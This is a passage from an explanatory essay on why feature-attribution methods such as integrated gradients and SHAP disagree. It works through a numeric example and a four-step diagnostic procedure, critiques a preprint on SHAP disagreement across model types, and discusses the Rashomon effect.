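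These tests show that disagreement is sometimes an error. Methods may still answer different questions, since each test begins by choosing one question. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem* combines both positions by attributing most disagreement to different questions while using simulations to check whether methods assign relevance correctly.

Some questions also remain open even when we know the model completely. We know the exact formula in the running example, but it does not determine whether integrated gradients' (8, 6) or the baseline Shapley value's (6, 8) is the right division of the output. How the output responds to a change, whether the model uses a feature, and whether a feature is related to the outcome are matters of fact, but dividing a joint effect requires choosing a rule.

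*Explainable AI needs formalization* warns that a company obliged to explain its decisions could exploit the inconsistency between methods to give almost any explanation it likes. If every method answers a legitimate question, the company can choose the question after seeing the answers. Specifying the question, baseline and method in advance prevents this. Sarpong and Commey's checklist requires them to be reported afterwards, which makes the choice visible but doesn't prevent it.

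### Working through one disagreement

Sarpong and Commey propose four steps for investigating a disagreement. We can apply them to (8, 6) and (6, 8).

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and score the same features. Both explain f, and both score x₁ and x₂.
2. Compare value functions and baselines. The baseline is (0, 0) for both. The Shapley value has a value function, but integrated gradients has a path instead.
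3. Estimate the numerical error. The Shapley calculation is exact. Software for integrated gradients replaces the integral with a sum over a number of steps. With ten steps and the gradient taken at the end of each, the result is (9.24, 6.62), which adds up to 15.86 instead of 14. With 100 steps it is (8.12, 6.06), so the values approach (8, 6) and the gap between the methods remains.
4. If everything matches, report a substantive disagreement.

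The procedure's second step is unclear. It mentions only value functions and baselines, so one could treat the two methods as matched and call their disagreement substantive. But Principle 1 also requires the same path. By that standard the methods do not match, and their disagreement reflects the choices rather than the model.

That verdict is too strong, because the gap also depends on the model. Integrated gradients and the baseline Shapley value agree on every model that is the sum of an additive model and a multilinear one. They disagree here by 2 on each feature, so f is not such a model and must contain an interaction in which at least one feature has a curved effect.

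We can find the curve by computing a few more outputs. With x₂ fixed at 2, the output is 2 at x₁ = 0, 5 at x₁ = 0.5 and 14 at x₁ = 1, whereas a straight line would give 8 at x₁ = 0.5. With x₂ fixed at 0, the output is 0 at all three values of x₁, so the curve appears only when x₂ is present. With x₁ fixed at 1, the output rises in a straight line from 0 to 7 to 14 as x₂ goes from 0 to 1 to 2. By investigating the disagreement, we have found the square on x₁, which neither attribution shows on its own.

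Principle 1 also has the opposite problem. If two methods match in every choice that defines the calculation, they must give identical results when computed exactly. Any remaining difference comes from numerical error or a software bug and is not evidence about the model. The most informative comparisons are between methods that differ in one known choice, because the gap then measures how much the model responds to that choice. This supports *XALIGN* (2026), a paper on tools for comparing explanations visually, which treats disagreement as a source of insight into the model. But the insight depends on knowing which choice differs. A gap between the gradient of a logit and the SHAP values of a probability could have several causes at once.

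The remaining difference does not show which attribution to use. Someone who wants to know which feature the output depends on more can instead compare the effects of specific changes to each feature. Raising x₁ by 1% increases the output by 0.24, while raising x₂ by 1% increases it by 0.14, so x₁ has the larger effect. Setting x₁ to zero leaves an output of 2, while setting x₂ to zero leaves 0, so here x₂ has the larger effect. Neither comparison requires a rule for dividing the 12 that the features produce together.

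### Disagreement between models

Explanations can also conflict because they describe different models. Two models can be equally accurate but compute different functions, and researchers call the existence of many such models the Rashomon effect.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, a preprint, compared SHAP values across models on 24 datasets. Its author trained four kinds of tree model and a logistic regression on each dataset, with three random seeds, and kept only the test cases for which all five models predicted the same label. Of 93,510 pairwise comparisons, 35.4% had a rank correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and logistic regression. For COMPAS defendants whom one tree model and logistic regression both rated high-risk, the main factor was prior convictions in the tree model and age in the logistic regression.

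The preprint concludes that the type of model drives the disagreement. Several problems make both that conclusion and the size of the effect uncertain.

- It calls the models prediction-equivalent, which it defines as giving the same prediction on every case in a dataset. But all five agreed on only 68.3% of test cases on average, and the comparison simply leaves out the rest.
- Agreement on a label is weak evidence that two models are similar. The scores 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂ are both 3 at (1, 1), so they give the same label there, but with a zero baseline their attributions are (2, 1) and (1, 2).
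- It used TreeSHAP for the tree models and KernelSHAP for logistic regression. The two can treat absent features differently, so the comparison between model types is partly a comparison between methods. When the author used LIME for all the models, on five datasets, the gap between the two averages fell from 0.26 to 0.08. The preprint attributes this to LIME's linear fits, but the mismatch in SHAP software could also contribute.
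- The control experiment compared XGBoost models trained on the same data with different seeds and found a correlation of exactly 1.000. With default settings, XGBoost uses no random sampling, so the seed has no effect and the experiment probably compared each model with a copy of itself.

The preprint's other results also complicate its conclusion. Among pairs of neural networks, 34.4% had a correlation below 0.5, close to the 40.1% for pairs of a linear and a tree model in the same experiment. According to its theorem, the gap disappears exactly when the true relationship has no interactions or the model types can represent the same functions. But y = x₁² + x₂ has no interactions, and if the features are independent and symmetric around zero, a linear model gives x₁ no weight while a tree model can learn the curve. The evidence supports the claim that accurate models often have different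 attributions, but it does not establish how often, or that model type is the main reason.

The pluralist argument is strongest here, because attributions that describe different functions can both be correct. A defendant assessed by the tree model has no use for an explanation of the logistic regression, which did not make the assessment. But a researcher who wants to learn what predicts reoffending should not treat either ranking as a fact about the world if equally accurate models rank the factors differently.

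Separating this source of disagreement from sampling error requires changing one random seed at a time. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* did this by varying the training seed with the explainer fixed, then the background sample with the model fixed. Retraining generally changed the explanations more on the two smaller datasets, and resampling the background changed them more on the two larger ones. Using more background rows would therefore reduce disagreement on the larger datasets but do little on the smaller ones.

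Some researchers average attributions over several models. Shapley values are linear, so with a shared baseline the average of the attributions (2, 1) and (1, 2) is the attribution for the average of the two models. It gives both features 1.5, which is true of neither model. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends reporting the average with its standard deviation across models, or with the share of models in which each feature is among the top k. It also advises treating cases as uncertain when accurate models disagree strongly on them, and not giving them a single unqualified explanation.
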